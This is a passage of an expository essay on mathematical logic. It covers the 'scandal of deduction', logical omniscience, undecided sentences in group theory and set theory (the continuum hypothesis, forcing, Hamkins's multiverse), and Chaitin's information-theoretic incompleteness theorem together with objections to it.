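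Daoud and Pakhomov then considered, for each n, the sentence that 2 has a y-th root for every whole number y from 2 to 2^(2^n). The language cannot pick out all the whole numbers, but surprisingly short formulas can pick out those up to a given limit. The least upper bound principle gives a short proof, because the y-th root of 2 is the least upper bound of the numbers whose y-th power is below 2, and the same argument works for every y at once. The other axioms treat each odd degree separately, so a proof from them has to use an axiom about equations of degree greater than 2^(2^n − 1). For n = 5 that is more than two billion, and writing out the axiom takes at least that many symbols.

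Daoud and Pakhomov found a similar gap between two sets of axioms for Presburger's theory. They also proved that every true sentence has a proof from the weaker set whose length is at most triple exponential in the length of the sentence. Singh and Parmar's definition does not distinguish the two sets, because they have the same models, but knowing one is very different from knowing the other for a person who has to find or read the proofs.

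### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers discussed this problem before anyone measured how long proofs have to be. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated it in 1934: an inference is invalid if its conclusion is not contained in the premises, and useless if its conclusion is no different from them, yet mathematicians make inferences that are both valid and useful. In 1945 Carl Hempel answered that a theorem such as Pythagoras's is new only psychologically, because it just makes us aware of something we had already accepted with the axioms.

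Jaakko Hintikka found this answer inadequate. C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problem of induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka added a "scandal of deduction". If Hempel were right, Hintikka argued, all the work of mathematicians would be "some sort of intellectual psychoanalysis", which eases mental blocks and discovers nothing. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, suggests that philosophers found Hempel's view attractive anyway because deduction cannot go wrong if its conclusion adds nothing.

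Hintikka proposed two measures of information in 1973. Depth information is what Carnap and Bar-Hillel had measured, and deduction never increases it. But no algorithm can calculate it for first-order logic in general, and Hintikka thought it nearly absurd to measure our information by something we cannot find out. Surface information is always calculable. It excludes only those possibilities whose inconsistency shows up at a given level of analysis, and deduction can increase it by bringing in further objects, as often happens in geometry. For example, the usual proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees uses a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side, which the theorem doesn't mention.

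Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The Scandal of Deduction*, agreed that there was a scandal but argued that Hintikka had not removed it. Surface information grows only in some deductions about relations between objects, and never in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") or in reasoning that attributes properties to single objects. Hintikka accepted this for propositional logic, where he thought inferences were uninformative because a mechanical method can check them all.

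The same argument would make the theory of the real numbers uninformative, because Tarski's method can check every sentence of that theory too. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, object that a method is of little use if nobody can carry it out. Hintikka required information to be calculable, and they require it to be calculable in a feasible time. For propositional logic, their objection relies on the widely held but unproved conjecture that no fast method exists, but Fischer and Rabin proved that none exists for the theory of the real numbers.

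D'Agostino and Floridi's own proposal sorts inferences by how much supposing they need. At depth 0, a reasoner uses only the information at hand. From "A is on or B is on" and "A is off", for instance, it follows at depth 0 that B is on. They compare this to the easy moves in a sudoku, where the numbers already in place leave only one possibility for a square. The following inference about the lamps is different:

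- A is on or B is on.
- If A is on, C is on.
- If B is on, C is on.
- Therefore, C is on.

At depth 0 we cannot get started, because the first premise doesn't tell us which lamp is on, and the other two help only if we know that A is on, B is on, or C is off. At depth 1 we can suppose something temporarily. Suppose A is on. Then C is on, by the second premise. Suppose instead that A is off. Then B is on, by the first premise, so C is on, by the third. C is on either way, so we can drop both suppositions and keep the conclusion.

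D'Agostino and Floridi call the suppositions virtual information, because the premises contain neither of them. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's terms, the conclusion still adds nothing, since C is on in every world that the premises allow. At depth 2, one may make a supposition inside another, and each further depth allows one more level of nesting. For each depth k, there is a method whose number of steps grows no faster than n^(2k+2), where n is the length of the problem, which gives n² at depth 0, n⁴ at depth 1 and n⁶ at depth 2. With no limit on depth, we get all of propositional logic, for which the known methods take exponential time.

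In this sense, a valid conclusion can be new regardless of anyone's psychology. But depth doesn't match difficulty very well. Most people see at a glance that C is on, which is a depth-1 inference, whereas a chain of a million depth-0 steps counts as uninformative even though nobody could follow it unaided. The hierarchy also covers only propositional logic, so it does not measure what Schütte and van der Waerden added to the axioms.

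### The ideal reasoner

Standard logics of knowledge have the same difficulty. In these logics, a person knows a sentence if it is true in every situation compatible with the person's information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a person therefore knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person who learned the axioms for the real numbers would then know the answer to Newton and Gregory's question.

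D'Agostino treats omniscience and the scandal of deduction as two aspects of one problem. He allows that a theory may describe ideal reasoners if real ones come reasonably close to them, as real surfaces may come close to being frictionless. But when a logical truth is too hard for someone to recognise, they have no practical way to distinguish it from a sentence that isn't a logical truth, and the difference may matter a great deal to their decisions. D'Agostino therefore requires that people who understand a sentence be able to tell, in practice, whether they have the information that it is true, that it is false, or neither.

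Singh and Parmar's definition doesn't mention a knower, but it gives the right answer about learning only if the knower is logically omniscient. Someone who knew the axioms of a complete theory and everything that follows from them would have nothing left to learn from it.

### Widening the class of models

Defenders of the claim have a good reply. We choose which models are admissible, and we need not admit only the models of a complete theory. Someone who has not yet accepted the axioms for the real numbers may also admit the rational numbers, which obey the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order too. "Every positive number has a square root" is true of the real numbers but false of the rationals, where 2 has no square root. So the sentence is informative relative to this wider class, and we can learn something from the axioms only because the laws of arithmetic and order by themselves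 are incomplete.

The reply applies to more than the axioms. The rule that x² + bx + c = 0 has a solution exactly when b² − 4c is at least 0 also fails among the rationals. If b = 0 and c = −2, then b² − 4c is positive, but the equation becomes x² = 2, which has no rational solution. A pupil who has met only fractions, and then learns of numbers for which the rule holds, has learned which kind of number system the lesson is about. Singh and Parmar's account describes the learning quite well here.

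It does not work for the 13 balls. Artin and Schreier showed that any number system that obeys the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order can be enlarged to one that satisfies all the axioms for the real numbers. If a thirteenth ball fitted in the smaller system, the same 39 coordinates would work in the larger one, where we know it doesn't fit. So the sentence is false in the rationals and in every other system that obeys the usual laws, and widening the class to include them all leaves it as uninformative as before.

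If we widened the class further to admit structures in which, say, a × b and b × a may differ, the sentence about the balls might be true in some of them. But Newton and Gregory both accepted the usual laws, including that a × b = b × a, and were unsure what follows from them.

Another option is to count a situation as possible until the reasoner has refuted it, which is close to Hintikka's idea of surface information. A thirteenth ball was possible in this sense until 1953, and ruling it out was informative. But some of the possibilities are then not models of anything, and a complete theory can have as many informative sentences as its users have unanswered questions. As with the lamps, something would have to be open at the start, but only in what the learner has worked out so far, so the theory itself could be complete.

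## Groups and sets: what an undecided sentence can mean

The theory of the real numbers has no undecided sentences. The axioms for groups leave many sentences undecided because they describe many different structures, as mathematicians intended. The axioms of set theory also leave sentences undecided, and logicians disagree about whether the reason is the same.

### What the group axioms leave open

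A group is a collection of things with a way of combining any two of them, written xy, that obeys three axioms:

- (xy)z = x(yz) for all x, y and z;
- there is an element 1 such that 1x = x1 = x for every x;
- every x has an inverse, which gives 1 when combined with x in either order.

These axioms leave "xy = yx for all x and y" undecided. The positive and negative whole numbers and 0 form a group under addition, with 0 in the role of 1. The sentence is true in this group because x + y = y + x. The ways of rearranging three cups in a row also form a group, where xy means doing x and then y. Suppose the cups start in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but swapping the last two and then the first two gives C, A, B. The results differ, so the sentence is false in this group.

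Mathematicians do not regard the gap as a defect. They chose the group axioms to cover numbers, rearrangements, rotations and much else, so that one proof would apply to all of them. An axiom that settled whether xy = yx would exclude many of these structures.

Singh and Parmar's claim fits this case better than any of the earlier ones. If all groups are admissible, "xy = yx for all x and y" is informative, because someone who hears that it holds in an unfamiliar group learns something that might not have been true. But most of what group theorists prove is uninformative by the same definition. One example is the theorem that if every element combined with itself gives 1, then xy = yx for all x and y. The inverse of xy is the inverse of y followed by the inverse of x, since undoing two steps means undoing the last one first. If every element is its own inverse, it follows that xy = yx. The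 theorem holds in every group, so it does not distinguish one group from another.

The incompleteness is also of the ordinary kind, which further axioms can remove. If we add "there are exactly five elements", the axioms prove that xy = yx. If we add "there are exactly six elements" instead, the sentence stays undecided, because there are two groups of that size, up to renaming their elements. One is addition on a six-hour clock, and the other is the rearrangements of three cups. If we also add that xy and yx sometimes differ, only the second group remains. The theory is then complete, and a machine can decide any sentence by checking the six elements.

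Some infinite groups also have complete theories with recognisable axioms. The fractions under addition are an example. Their theory follows from the group axioms and the statements that xy = yx, that there is more than one element, and that for each n from 2 upwards, every element is the sum of n copies of exactly one element.

Two examples show that the group axioms are incomplete, so Gödel's theorem is not needed to explain why. Tarski did, however, use Gödel's methods to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence, whether it follows from the group axioms.

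### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. In the 1870s the German mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers and the natural numbers do not have the same size. He later gave a proof that uses endless sequences of 0s and 1s. There are as many of these sequences as there are real numbers. Given any list of such sequences, one for each natural number, we can construct a sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so no list contains them all.

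Cantor's continuum hypothesis, from 1878, is that every infinite set of real numbers has either the size of the natural numbers or the size of all the real numbers. Hilbert put it first on his 1900 list of problems. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger size and ℵ₂ for the one after that. In ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that there are ℵ₁ real numbers.

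Gödel showed, in work published by 1940, that ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis. He built a restricted universe of sets, called L, in stages. The first stage is empty, and each new stage contains the sets that a formula can pick out from the stage before. There is one stage for each ordinal, including the infinite ones. Gödel proved that all the axioms of ZFC are true in L.

The continuum hypothesis is also true in L. Each real number corresponds to a set of natural numbers, and Gödel showed that every set of natural numbers in L appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it (a countable set is one no larger than the set of natural numbers). There are ℵ₁ such stages, and each contains only countably many sets, so L has ℵ₁ real numbers. If ZFC refuted the continuum hypothesis, the hypothesis would be false in L, so ZFC does not refute it unless ZFC is inconsistent.

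The American mathematician Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. *The Continuum Hypothesis* (Woodin, 2019) describes Cohen's method, forcing, in terms of "blueprints" that a model of ZFC contains for larger models. Suppose we want to add ℵ₂ new real numbers, each an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, to a countable model M. The blueprint consists of finite pieces of information, each fixing finitely many digits of finitely many of the new numbers.

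We then choose longer and longer pieces that fit together. If a requirement can be described in M and every piece can be extended to meet it, we make sure that some chosen piece does. There are only countably many such requirements, so we can deal with them one by one. For example, any piece leaves almost all digits open, so we can always extend it to make two given new numbers differ. The new numbers are therefore all different. Cohen also had to show that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ in M are still different sizes in the larger model. Because they are, the larger model has at least ℵ₂ real numbers, and the hypothesis is false there.

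A different blueprint makes the hypothesis true. According to Woodin, every model of ZFC contains blueprints of both kinds. Mathematicians have since used forcing on many other questions, including some outside set theory. In 1974 Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC does not settle the Whitehead problem, a question about commutative groups.

Like the argument about groups, the proofs of Gödel and Cohen produce one structure where the sentence is true and another where it is false. They do not use the incompleteness theorems. Cohen's larger model has new sets of numbers but no new numbers, so every sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value in it as in M. Forcing therefore cannot show that a sentence like PA's Gödel sentence is undecided.

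Stronger theories prove the Gödel sentences of weaker ones, but the standard way of strengthening ZFC has not settled the continuum hypothesis. Set theorists add large cardinal axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sizes exist. Even a modest one proves that ZFC is consistent, and in 1947 Gödel suggested that these axioms might settle the continuum hypothesis too. But Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that if there is a model with a measurable cardinal, one type of large cardinal, then there are models with a measurable cardinal where the hypothesis is true and others where it is false. Müller and Sargsyan (2024), in *Gödel's Program in Set Theory*, report that the same holds for every other known large cardinal axiom.

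### One universe of sets

Gödel still thought that the continuum hypothesis was either true or false. *Universism and Extensions of V* (2017) uses the name universism for the view that a single universe contains all the sets and cannot be extended. On this view, Cohen's models are just sets inside that universe that satisfy ZFC. They show that ZFC is too weak, much as nonstandard models show that Peano arithmetic is, and the remedy is to find better axioms.

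The best evidence for this programme comes from sets of real numbers that formulas can define. ZFC already proves that the simplest of these, such as the closed sets, cannot have a size between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. It leaves a version of the question open for the projective sets, which are defined by formulas that range over all the real numbers. Woodin proved in 1984 that this version is true if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a kind of large cardinal named after him. So new axioms have settled a family of questions that ZFC could not, though only for definable sets.

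For arbitrary sets, the candidate axioms conflict. The axiom that every set is in L implies the continuum hypothesis, but most set theorists reject this axiom because it rules out measurable cardinals. Under forcing axioms, roughly, the universe already contains much of what forcing could add. The strong ones imply that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, so the hypothesis is false.

In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that one of two rival axioms implies the other. Both axioms refute the continuum hypothesis, and *How Many Numbers Exist?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) reported that the proof strengthened the case against it. *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Asperó and Schindler, 2026) describes how such work has revived the problem.

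Woodin once argued against the continuum hypothesis and now argues for it. He proposes an axiom called V = Ultimate-L, which is meant to do for the whole universe what L did, but without excluding large cardinals. It implies the hypothesis and, in Woodin's words, "completely negates the ramifications of Cohen's method". His case rests on a conjecture that, given a large enough cardinal, one can prove that a model of this axiom exists that closely resembles the full universe. The claim that such a proof exists is a statement about numbers, so Woodin insists that it must be true or false. He thinks the axiom is very likely the missing one if the conjecture is true, but his programme for understanding the universe fails if it is false.

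Recent results make the second outcome look more likely than it did in 2019. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) recounts a theorem of Woodin's that if a certain large cardinal exists, the universe is either very close to or very far from HOD, the class of sets that formulas can define from ordinals alone. Woodin conjectured that ZFC proves it is close. *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024) introduces exacting cardinals, a new type of large cardinal. If ZFC is consistent with suitable exacting and extendible cardinals together, both that conjecture and a weak form of the Ultimate-L conjecture are false. *Sealing the universe* (2026), the abstract of a lecture by Sandra Müller of TU Wien, reports that established methods for building models like L provably fail for some cardinals well short of the largest. These results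 weaken the best current argument for the continuum hypothesis, but they don't show that it is false.

### Many universes

Joel David Hamkins, a set theorist and philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, rejects the search for a missing axiom. He holds that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and none of them is the real one. *Formalism 25* (2025) explains that he sees the continuum hypothesis as a "switch" that can be turned on or off by passing from one universe to another. In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) says it is a mistake to call the hypothesis an open question, because what set theorists already know about how it behaves across the universes is the answer.

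Hamkins also argues that no new axiom will settle the continuum hypothesis. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis is true and in universes where it is false, and found both kinds good. If someone proposed an axiom that implied the hypothesis was false, they would have to dismiss their experience of the universes where it is true. He compares this to asking people who know Manhattan to accept a principle implying that only Brooklyn exists.

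A supporter of a single universe of sets can answer that working in a model does not show that the model contains all the sets. Number theorists can reason about nonstandard models of Peano arithmetic, and few conclude that arithmetic has no fixed subject. This answer is strong only if our idea of "all sets" is as clear as our idea of "all natural numbers", which is the point in dispute.

In the 2024 paper, Hamkins imagines that Newton and Leibniz had explained their infinitely small quantities as members of a second number system, the hyperreals, alongside the real numbers. Mathematicians would eventually have wanted axioms that describe this system uniquely, as they have for the natural and real numbers. A natural description is the smallest system that satisfies the usual axioms for the real numbers and always has another number between a rising sequence of numbers and a falling sequence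 above it. Exactly one system fits this description if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. Hamkins argues that mathematicians in this imagined history would have adopted the hypothesis as a basic axiom and regarded Cohen's models, in which it is false, as strange.

Hamkins notes that even without the hypothesis, ZFC proves that one such system fits inside all the others, so the imagined mathematicians could have had a distinguished hyperreal system anyway. The example still makes it plausible that the order of discoveries partly determines which axioms seem obvious. Universists can accept that, since the order in which people find evidence does not determine what the evidence is about.

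Other pluralists go further. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) studies a formal theory of many universes of sets. The continuum hypothesis is true in some of these universes and false in others. In the larger universe that contains them, every set is countable, so there is no set of all real numbers whose size could be in question.

Under Singh and Parmar's definition, whether the continuum hypothesis is informative depends on this dispute. If there is one universe and we admit only that one, the hypothesis is uninformative, though nobody knows whether it is true. If we admit all of Hamkins's universes, it is informative in the same way as "xy = yx". But in Hamkins's view, our knowledge of the hypothesis consists of general facts, such as that every universe has an extension where it is true and another where it is false. Those facts hold in every universe, so they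 are uninformative by the definition.

### No definite question

The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman thought that the continuum hypothesis was not a definite mathematical problem. He accepted that every sentence about the natural numbers is true or false. But the hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, including sets that no rule describes, and he found the idea of an arbitrary set inherently vague.

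Feferman also proposed a formal test. In his theory, ordinary logic applies to statements that range over the members of a given set, such as the set of real numbers. Statements about all sets follow a weaker logic, in which "A or not A" needs a proof. He conjectured that the theory cannot prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is not", and Michael Rathjen proved the conjecture in 2016. But the theory treats the totality of sets as indefinite from the start, so someone who believes in a single universe of sets has no reason to adopt it.

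Mumford and Friedman (2026), in *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician*, take a position in between. They accept the real numbers as given and admit only sets that one can construct from them in stages, much as Gödel constructed L. They also adopt a principle about random numbers from Christopher Freiling, who argued against the continuum hypothesis in 1986.

Freiling imagined two people each throwing a dart at a line without knowing about the other's throw. If the hypothesis is true, we can arrange the points of the line in an order where each has only countably many points before it. A countable set of points has total length 0, so neither dart should land on a point that comes before the other's. But if the darts hit different points, one of the points must come before the other.

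The weak step is assuming that this intuition about chance applies to every way of assigning such small sets to points. A theorem supports the intuition when the assignment is regular enough for standard probability theory, but the ordering in Freiling's argument is not that regular. His version for infinitely many darts even contradicts the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC. Mumford and Friedman accept that consequence and keep only a weaker form of choice.

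They also describe a theory, T*, whose well-founded models (those without infinite descending chains of members) all satisfy the same sentences. T* is incomplete, as Gödel's theorem requires, but its well-founded models form a semantically complete class in Singh and Parmar's sense. Mumford and Friedman recommend T* as "an antidote to Gödel" for mathematicians who want unique answers to all their questions. They therefore treat semantic completeness, which Singh and Parmar regard as incompatible with knowledge, as a reason to adopt the theory.

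### Undecided sentences as several structures in one

In *Undecidability and unpredictability* (2020), the physicist Markus Müller applies the lesson of cases like group theory to the first incompleteness theorem. His main example is geometry. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from the other axioms. In the 19th century they found geometries that satisfy the other axioms but not the postulate. Müller concludes that whether the postulate is true had no answer until one chose a geometry.

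Müller defines a structure as whatever a consistent theory describes, or more formally as the collection of all the theory's models. Adding an axiom gives a "more differentiated" structure. If a theory leaves a sentence undecided, its structure has at least two differentiations, one where the sentence is true and one where it is false. In the original structure the sentence is neither, just as an embryonic stem cell is not yet any particular type of cell. Müller therefore takes Gödel's theorem to mean that every sufficiently interesting structure has several distinct differentiations. On this view, proving a sentence undecided teaches us something about the structure, and no hidden fact about the sentence's truth remains.

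Müller's example contains an error. He lists elliptic geometry, which resembles the geometry of a sphere, among the geometries that satisfy all the axioms other than the parallel postulate. He also says those axioms prove that an exterior angle of a triangle is larger than either opposite interior angle, but this fails on a sphere. A triangle with one corner at the pole and two on the equator has right angles at both equatorial corners, so the exterior angle at one equals the interior angle at the other. Elliptic geometry must therefore give up more than the parallel postulate. Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry are still enough for his argument.

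The reading works well for groups, since nobody thinks the group axioms describe one particular group. For set theory, it is close to Hamkins's view. Arithmetic is harder, because most mathematicians take it to be about one structure, the ordinary numbers. By Müller's definition, the structure that PA describes also includes all the nonstandard models, and PA's Gödel sentence is neither true nor false of it. He knows this conflicts with the usual picture of the natural numbers as something that "sits there" with all its properties fixed, and he asks us to give up that picture.

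There are two reasons not to. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that his axioms for the natural numbers have only one model, apart from differences in the names of its elements. His principle of induction, unlike PA's, covers every set of numbers, including the set of ordinary numbers inside a nonstandard model, so it excludes the extra elements. Although he is a pluralist about sets, Hamkins cites this proof as the pattern for how mathematicians specify a structure.

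Müller could reply that "every set of numbers" is itself a phrase from set theory, which has many models, so arithmetic is no more definite than the continuum hypothesis. But moving to one of Cohen's models can change the truth value of the hypothesis and never that of an arithmetical sentence, which counts against this reply.

The second reason comes from Müller's own definition, which applies only to consistent theories. Whether PA is consistent is a question about numbers, and if PA is consistent, it leaves that question undecided. If undecided questions had no answer, there would be no answer to whether PA is consistent, and so none to whether PA describes a structure. Müller can say that a stronger theory settles the question, but the same problem arises for that theory. His definition therefore needs at least some undecided sentences to be simply true.

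So an undecided sentence always shows that a theory has several kinds of model, as Müller says. Whether the sentence has an answer depends on whether the people using the theory mean a particular one of those models, and the theorem does not determine that.

Müller extends the idea to physics, though he says that Gödel's results do not apply directly there. In special relativity, whether two distant events happened at the same time often has no answer until one specifies a frame of reference. He suggests that there may similarly be no fact about the exact result of a future quantum measurement, rather than a fact we don't know.

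### Kiefer's argument about physics

Claus Kiefer, a physicist at the University of Cologne, thinks that undecided sentences do limit physics. In his prize-winning essay *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* (2023), he asks whether physicists could ever know that a theory was final. General relativity and most attempts at a unified theory, including string theory, treat space and time as a continuum, with as many points as there are real numbers. Kiefer argues that any such theory has to deal with the continuum hypothesis, which is undecidable. He concludes that if space-time is continuous at the fundamental level, we will never know its microstructure. He also concludes that we can never decide whether a theory is final unless space-time is discrete and the world has only finitely many degrees of freedom.

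The essay repeatedly gives the size of the real numbers as ℵ₁, which is what the continuum hypothesis states. That slip is easy to correct, but the larger problem is that Kiefer names no physical prediction that depends on the hypothesis, and there is reason to doubt that current theories make any.

The continuum hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, while physicists work with points, functions and equations. Mumford and Friedman note that almost all standard analysis, including the theory of partial differential equations, fits into second-order arithmetic, a theory of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Such a set can represent a real number, but sets of real numbers cannot be described directly in the theory, so the hypothesis cannot be stated there in its usual form. Sets of intermediate size would also have to be very strange, since ZFC proves that no closed set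 has intermediate size. A future physical theory might conceivably use such sets, but a theory can use a continuum without assuming that they exist.

Kiefer also has an argument that does not involve the continuum hypothesis. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether a gap remains between its lowest energy and the next as the system becomes infinitely large. Kiefer suggests that the same difficulty affects quantum gravity, where the central equation makes sense in the usual formalism only if 0 is one of a discrete set of possible energies. This is a more direct link between Gödel's work and physics. But the theorem rules out only a single method for all such systems. Physicists need the answer for one system, and as with the group axioms, the lack of a general method does not stop them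 from finding it.

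## All the truths of arithmetic: a complete system no one can write down

Cohen's method can change whether the continuum hypothesis is true, but not whether a sentence about the natural numbers is true. Logicians call the set of all sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers true arithmetic. It is consistent because a sentence and its negation are never both true, and complete because one of them is always true. It includes every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA), as well as Con(PA), Goodstein's theorem and every other arithmetical truth that PA cannot prove.

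### Why no algorithm can list it

Gödel's first theorem implies that no algorithm can recognise a set of axioms for true arithmetic. This can also be shown directly, starting from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever halt. *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), by Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician then at IBM, gives a short proof of Turing's result. The proof numbers all the programs that take a number as input and defines F(n) as one more than the output of program n on input n, or 0 if program n never halts on that input. No program computes F, because if program k did, F(k) would equal F(k) + 1. But if an algorithm could always tell whether a program halts, F would be easy to compute.

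Suppose an algorithm could list every true sentence of arithmetic. Numbers can code computations just as they code proofs, so "program n halts on input n" can be written as a sentence about numbers. Either that sentence or its negation is true, so one of them would eventually appear on the list. We could then find out whether program n halts on input n, for any n, by waiting to see which one appears. Turing's result rules this out.

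Gödel first came across incompleteness by comparing truth with proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was trying to help Hilbert's program in 1930 by proving the consistency of second-order arithmetic with the methods of ordinary arithmetic. He needed to define arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic, and found that no formula does so. But a formula does define the sentences that a system like PA proves. The true sentences and the provable sentences are therefore different sets, and if everything provable is true, some truths are unprovable. This argument doesn't give an example of an unprovable truth. It also relies on the notion of truth, which some philosophers in Vienna at the time distrusted, so Gödel reworked it to assume only the stronger form of consistency that Rosser later showed was unnecessary.

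By Lindenbaum's theorem, every consistent theory has a consistent complete extension, and PA has many besides true arithmetic. We can build one by going through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and adding each one that the theory so far does not refute. No algorithm can do this check for PA, and the result depends on the order of the sentences. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first, we add it, because PA does not refute it. The final theory is then consistent and complete but false of the ordinary numbers. No algorithm can list the sentences of any of these complete theories.

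### Strings that no short program prints

Chaitin also found a version of the first incompleteness theorem about the length of computer programs. A string is a row of 0s and 1s, and its complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string that repeats 000101 a million times has six million bits, but a very short program prints it. The complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, because we can put the same translator in front of every program.

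Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 programs with fewer than 990 bits, and each prints at most one string. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, more than 1,024 times as many, so over 99.9% of them have a complexity of at least 990. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, asks why nobody should buy software that claims to shrink every long file by at least 10%. The reason is again that there are too few short files.

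Although nearly all long strings are complex, a given theory can prove that particular strings are complex only up to a fixed bound. Suppose that T is a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, and that an algorithm can recognise its axioms. Suppose also that a program searches the proofs in T until it finds one of a sentence of the form "string x has complexity above 20,000", and then prints x. The program takes 10,000 bits, plus 15 bits for writing 20,000 in binary. If it found such a proof, the complexity of x would be at most 10,015, and the sentence that T had proved would be false.

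A consistent T cannot prove such a false sentence. If some program of 20,000 bits or fewer prints x, running it confirms this, and T can reproduce the calculation. T would then prove both the sentence and its negation. So the search never succeeds, and T proves of no string that its complexity is above 20,000. The argument works for any large enough bound L, because writing L takes only about log₂ L bits. The proof is related to a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, about "the least natural number not definable in under fifteen English words". That phrase has eleven words, so it defines the number in under fifteen.

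*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) proves a version that needs only consistency. An algorithm can calculate a suitable bound from a description of T, but no algorithm can then find a string whose complexity exceeds it. Shen roughly estimates that the bound is at most 100,000 for arithmetic or set theory, given natural choices of programming language. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the string almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, but neither theory can prove this.

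Chaitin's theorem also leads to a proof of the second incompleteness theorem that does not use a Gödel sentence. Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz found it, and *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) gives a variant. Call a number simple if a program of at most L bits prints it, where L is the bound for T. Choose N so large that the numbers from 0 to N cannot all be simple. Suppose that all the numbers from 1 to N were simple. T could confirm this by running the short programs, and would then prove that 0 is not simple. By Chaitin's theorem, T cannot prove this if it is consistent, so the numbers from 1 to N are not all simple.

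We can then remove 1 in the same way, then 2, and so on. In the end no numbers are left, yet one of them is supposed not to be simple, which is a contradiction. The argument breaks down because removing any number after 0 requires T to have proved the previous conclusion, and each of those conclusions depends on the consistency of T. If T could prove its own consistency, it could complete every step and reach the contradiction.

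### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin thought his theorem explained why incompleteness occurs. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974), he measured a theory's axioms in bits, treating them as a program that lists its theorems. He proved that if a theory has n bits of axioms and proves only true statements about complexity, it cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above n + c, where c is the same for every theory. In cases like this, he wrote, "one only gets out of a set of axioms what one puts in". In 1982 he said he would like to be able to say that a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of axioms.

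On this reading, incompleteness is normal, because a finite list of axioms contains a limited amount of information and arithmetic has no such limit. Chaitin concluded that mathematicians should be more willing to adopt new axioms based on evidence, as physicists do. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists were already using as an unproved assumption.

 

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) still teaches Chaitin's reading and describes his theorem as making incompleteness inevitable. It gives the example that if the axioms of ZFC amount to 5,000 bits, ZFC cannot prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has complexity above 5,000, though nearly all such strings do.

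Chaitin also showed that about n bits of axioms are enough to find every string of complexity up to n. The only special axiom needed is one that gives how many programs of up to n bits halt. Given that number, we run all these programs side by side until that many have halted, and we then know that the rest never will.

Another such axiom gives the first n binary digits of a number Chaitin called Ω, the probability that a computer halts if coin tosses determine each bit of its program. (No program in the language may be the beginning of another.) A halting program of k bits adds 1/2ᵏ to Ω. We run all programs side by side and add these amounts as programs halt. Once the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits, no other program of up to n bits can halt, because it would push the total past Ω.

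If n is large enough to cover a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, these digits determine whether ZFC is consistent. But the computation would take far too long, and Chaitin remarked that "the ideal, perfect mathematical axiom is in fact useless".

### What the bound measures

The logician Michiel van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that the bound depends only on what a theory proves about complexity, not on all the information the theory contains. He pointed out that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and set theory have the same bound. Raatikainen went further in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), arguing that the bound reflects how programs are numbered.

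Raatikainen measures the complexity of a string by the number of the first program that prints it, in some numbering of all programs. Suppose we renumber the programs so that program 0 searches for a ZFC proof that some string has complexity above 0, and prints that string. If the search succeeded, the string would have complexity 0, and ZFC would have proved something false. So if every statement of this kind that ZFC proves is true, its bound is 0, and so is the bound of every weaker theory, down to Robinson arithmetic. We can also make the bound as large as we like by numbering the programs so that program 1 prints a theory's axioms and a huge run of the programs after it obviously print nothing. The theory can then prove that some string has an enormous complexity, although its axioms have complexity 1.

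Raatikainen admits that these numberings are bizarre, but denies that any one numbering is the natural one. His better argument applies to every numbering. The lowest possible bound depends on the first program that never halts, but that the theory cannot prove never halts. If the theory cannot rule out that this program prints x, it cannot prove that the complexity of x is higher than the program's number.

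We can therefore raise the bound of Robinson arithmetic to that of second-order arithmetic, or higher, by adding finitely many true axioms of the form "this program never halts". Even with these axioms, Robinson arithmetic would prove hardly any mathematics, whereas second-order arithmetic proves almost all ordinary mathematics. Chaitin's proof gives a bound that is high enough, but not necessarily the lowest one.

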